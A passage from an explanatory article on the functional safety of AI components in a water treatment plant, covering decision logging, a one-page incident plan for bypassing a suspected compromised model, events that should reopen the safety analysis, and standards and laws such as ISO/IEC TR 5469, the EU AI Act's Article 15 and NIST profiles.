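For each of B's estimates, the water plant should store the input sensor readings, the estimate, the model version, the analyser's reading and the PLC's response. If B reported 0.2 mg/L, engineers can use the stored inputs to check whether B misjudged good readings or estimated correctly from false ones. One 100-byte record per second comes to about 3 GB a year, which is cheap to store. A driverless car's cameras produce far more data, so its designers may have to keep only the minutes around an unusual event, and those recordings could miss a slow attack.

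The logs are also useful when nothing has gone wrong, because every target that the gateway rejects and every disagreement between B and the analyser is a test of the design that nobody had to set up. TR 5469 recommends adding reported incidents to the set of test scenarios, so that the next version of B is tested on the situations that the previous version handled badly.

### Plans that say how to bypass the AI

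Adding an AI component creates new ways for the plant to fail, and an incident plan written before the AI was installed won't cover them. The steps for bypassing the AI belong in the plant's existing incident plan, as CISA and its partners advise, because an operator who sees a strange chlorine reading doesn't yet know whether the AI caused it.

For a suspected compromise of B, the plan could fit on one page:

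1. Any operator may switch the PLC from B to the analyser, without asking anyone.
2. The operator tests a water sample by hand and compares it with the analyser.
3. If the two disagree, or the PLC behaves oddly, the operator switches the pump to its dial.
4. Staff unplug B's server from the network but leave it running, because switching it off would erase evidence in its memory.
5. Staff copy the logs before anyone restarts or updates anything.
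6. The supervisor warns other plants if they use the same model, software or supplier.

The steps are ordered so that protecting the water comes before investigating the intrusion. Leaving an intruder in control of a measurement is dangerous, though IT staff might prefer to watch them for a while to learn how they got in, which can be sensible in an office. A printed copy of the page should hang next to the pump, since the operators may need it when the network is down.

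### Changes that reopen the analysis

The record describes the plant on the day someone wrote it. At least the following changes should reopen it:

- a new or retrained model, or a vendor's update that adds an AI feature;
- a new consumer of an existing output, such as a display that starts to show B's estimate;
- a change to an account, a firewall rule or a network connection;
- a change to the physical process, its sensors or its limits;
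- the loss of staff whom a fallback depends on;
- an incident at another site with the same component.

A change to the process can break protections that don't involve a model, even if no AI component changes. Suppose the waterworks takes half the tank out of service for repairs. With 1,000 m³ and the same flow, the time constant falls from 4 hours to 2. A full dose now takes the outlet from 1.0 to 4.0 mg/L in 49 minutes instead of 97. The separate device reaches its trip point after 30 minutes and needs another 15, so the margin shrinks from 22 minutes to under 4. If the switch to the dial fails, the second stage starts at 3.5 mg/L and acts 15 minutes later, when the outlet is at about 4.3, so that stage no longer protects the plant.

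The engineer can reopen the analysis without repeating all of it by searching the record for every entry that mentions the changed part and recalculating those. For the smaller tank, those are all the entries that include a time.

### Standards and laws

ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes methods and doesn't impose requirements. It sorts AI by how it relates to a safety system. At level A, the AI is part of the running safety system. At level B, engineers use it only to develop that system. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. At level D, separation prevents it from affecting the safety function at all. In the water plant, the separate device is the safety system, so A and B are at level C, and D is at level D as long as its data leaves through a diode. C would move up to level B if someone used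 it to draft the device's program.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards fully cover Class I. Class II needs extra methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III in 2024. A simple formula that engineers can inspect may be in Class I, while TR 5469 says deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III. It also says some safety standards forbid AI outright. Its scheme assumes that a component at levels A to C doesn't learn while it operates, so the scheme wouldn't cover a version of B that kept adjusting itself.

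In August 2026, the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) still listed TR 5469 as current. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain actual requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing safety standards don't comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. BSI says the series also considers how security threats can affect safety, which matters for a component like B. Part 1 sets requirements for use alongside existing safety standards and Part 2 gives guidance, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. Part 3 gives examples, and the vote on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. A committee draft can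 still change considerably, so a plant shouldn't yet write its clauses into a contract.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose throughout their life. Their instructions must state how accurate they are. The systems must cope with errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. They must also resist attempts to alter their behaviour, including poisoned data, altered models and misleading inputs. The article does not specify an acceptable failure rate or a required number of tests.

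High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Whether B is a safety component is debatable, because its failure could endanger the town but its purpose isn't to protect anyone. Most of the duties fall on the system's developer, which would be the waterworks if it trained B.

These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as water supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A component that a plant buys today will probably still be running on both dates, so the buyer has good reason to ask for the Article 15 evidence now.

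NIST's profile for critical infrastructure is at the earliest stage of the four, and its April 2026 concept note contains no requirements. In the note, Sheh and Stanley say the profile will help operators choose ways to manage risk and explain their needs to developers. They want it to cover predictable behaviour, explanations, resistance to attack and rigorous testing. One of their examples, an optimiser that degrades gracefully in bad conditions and alerts its human supervisors, resembles A.

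A different NIST document with a similar name, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), covers cybersecurity in any organisation that uses AI, defends itself with AI or faces attackers who use it. It is a preliminary draft whose comment period ended on 30 January 2026. A waterworks could use it to protect B's server, but would need another source to decide what the pump should do when that protection fails.
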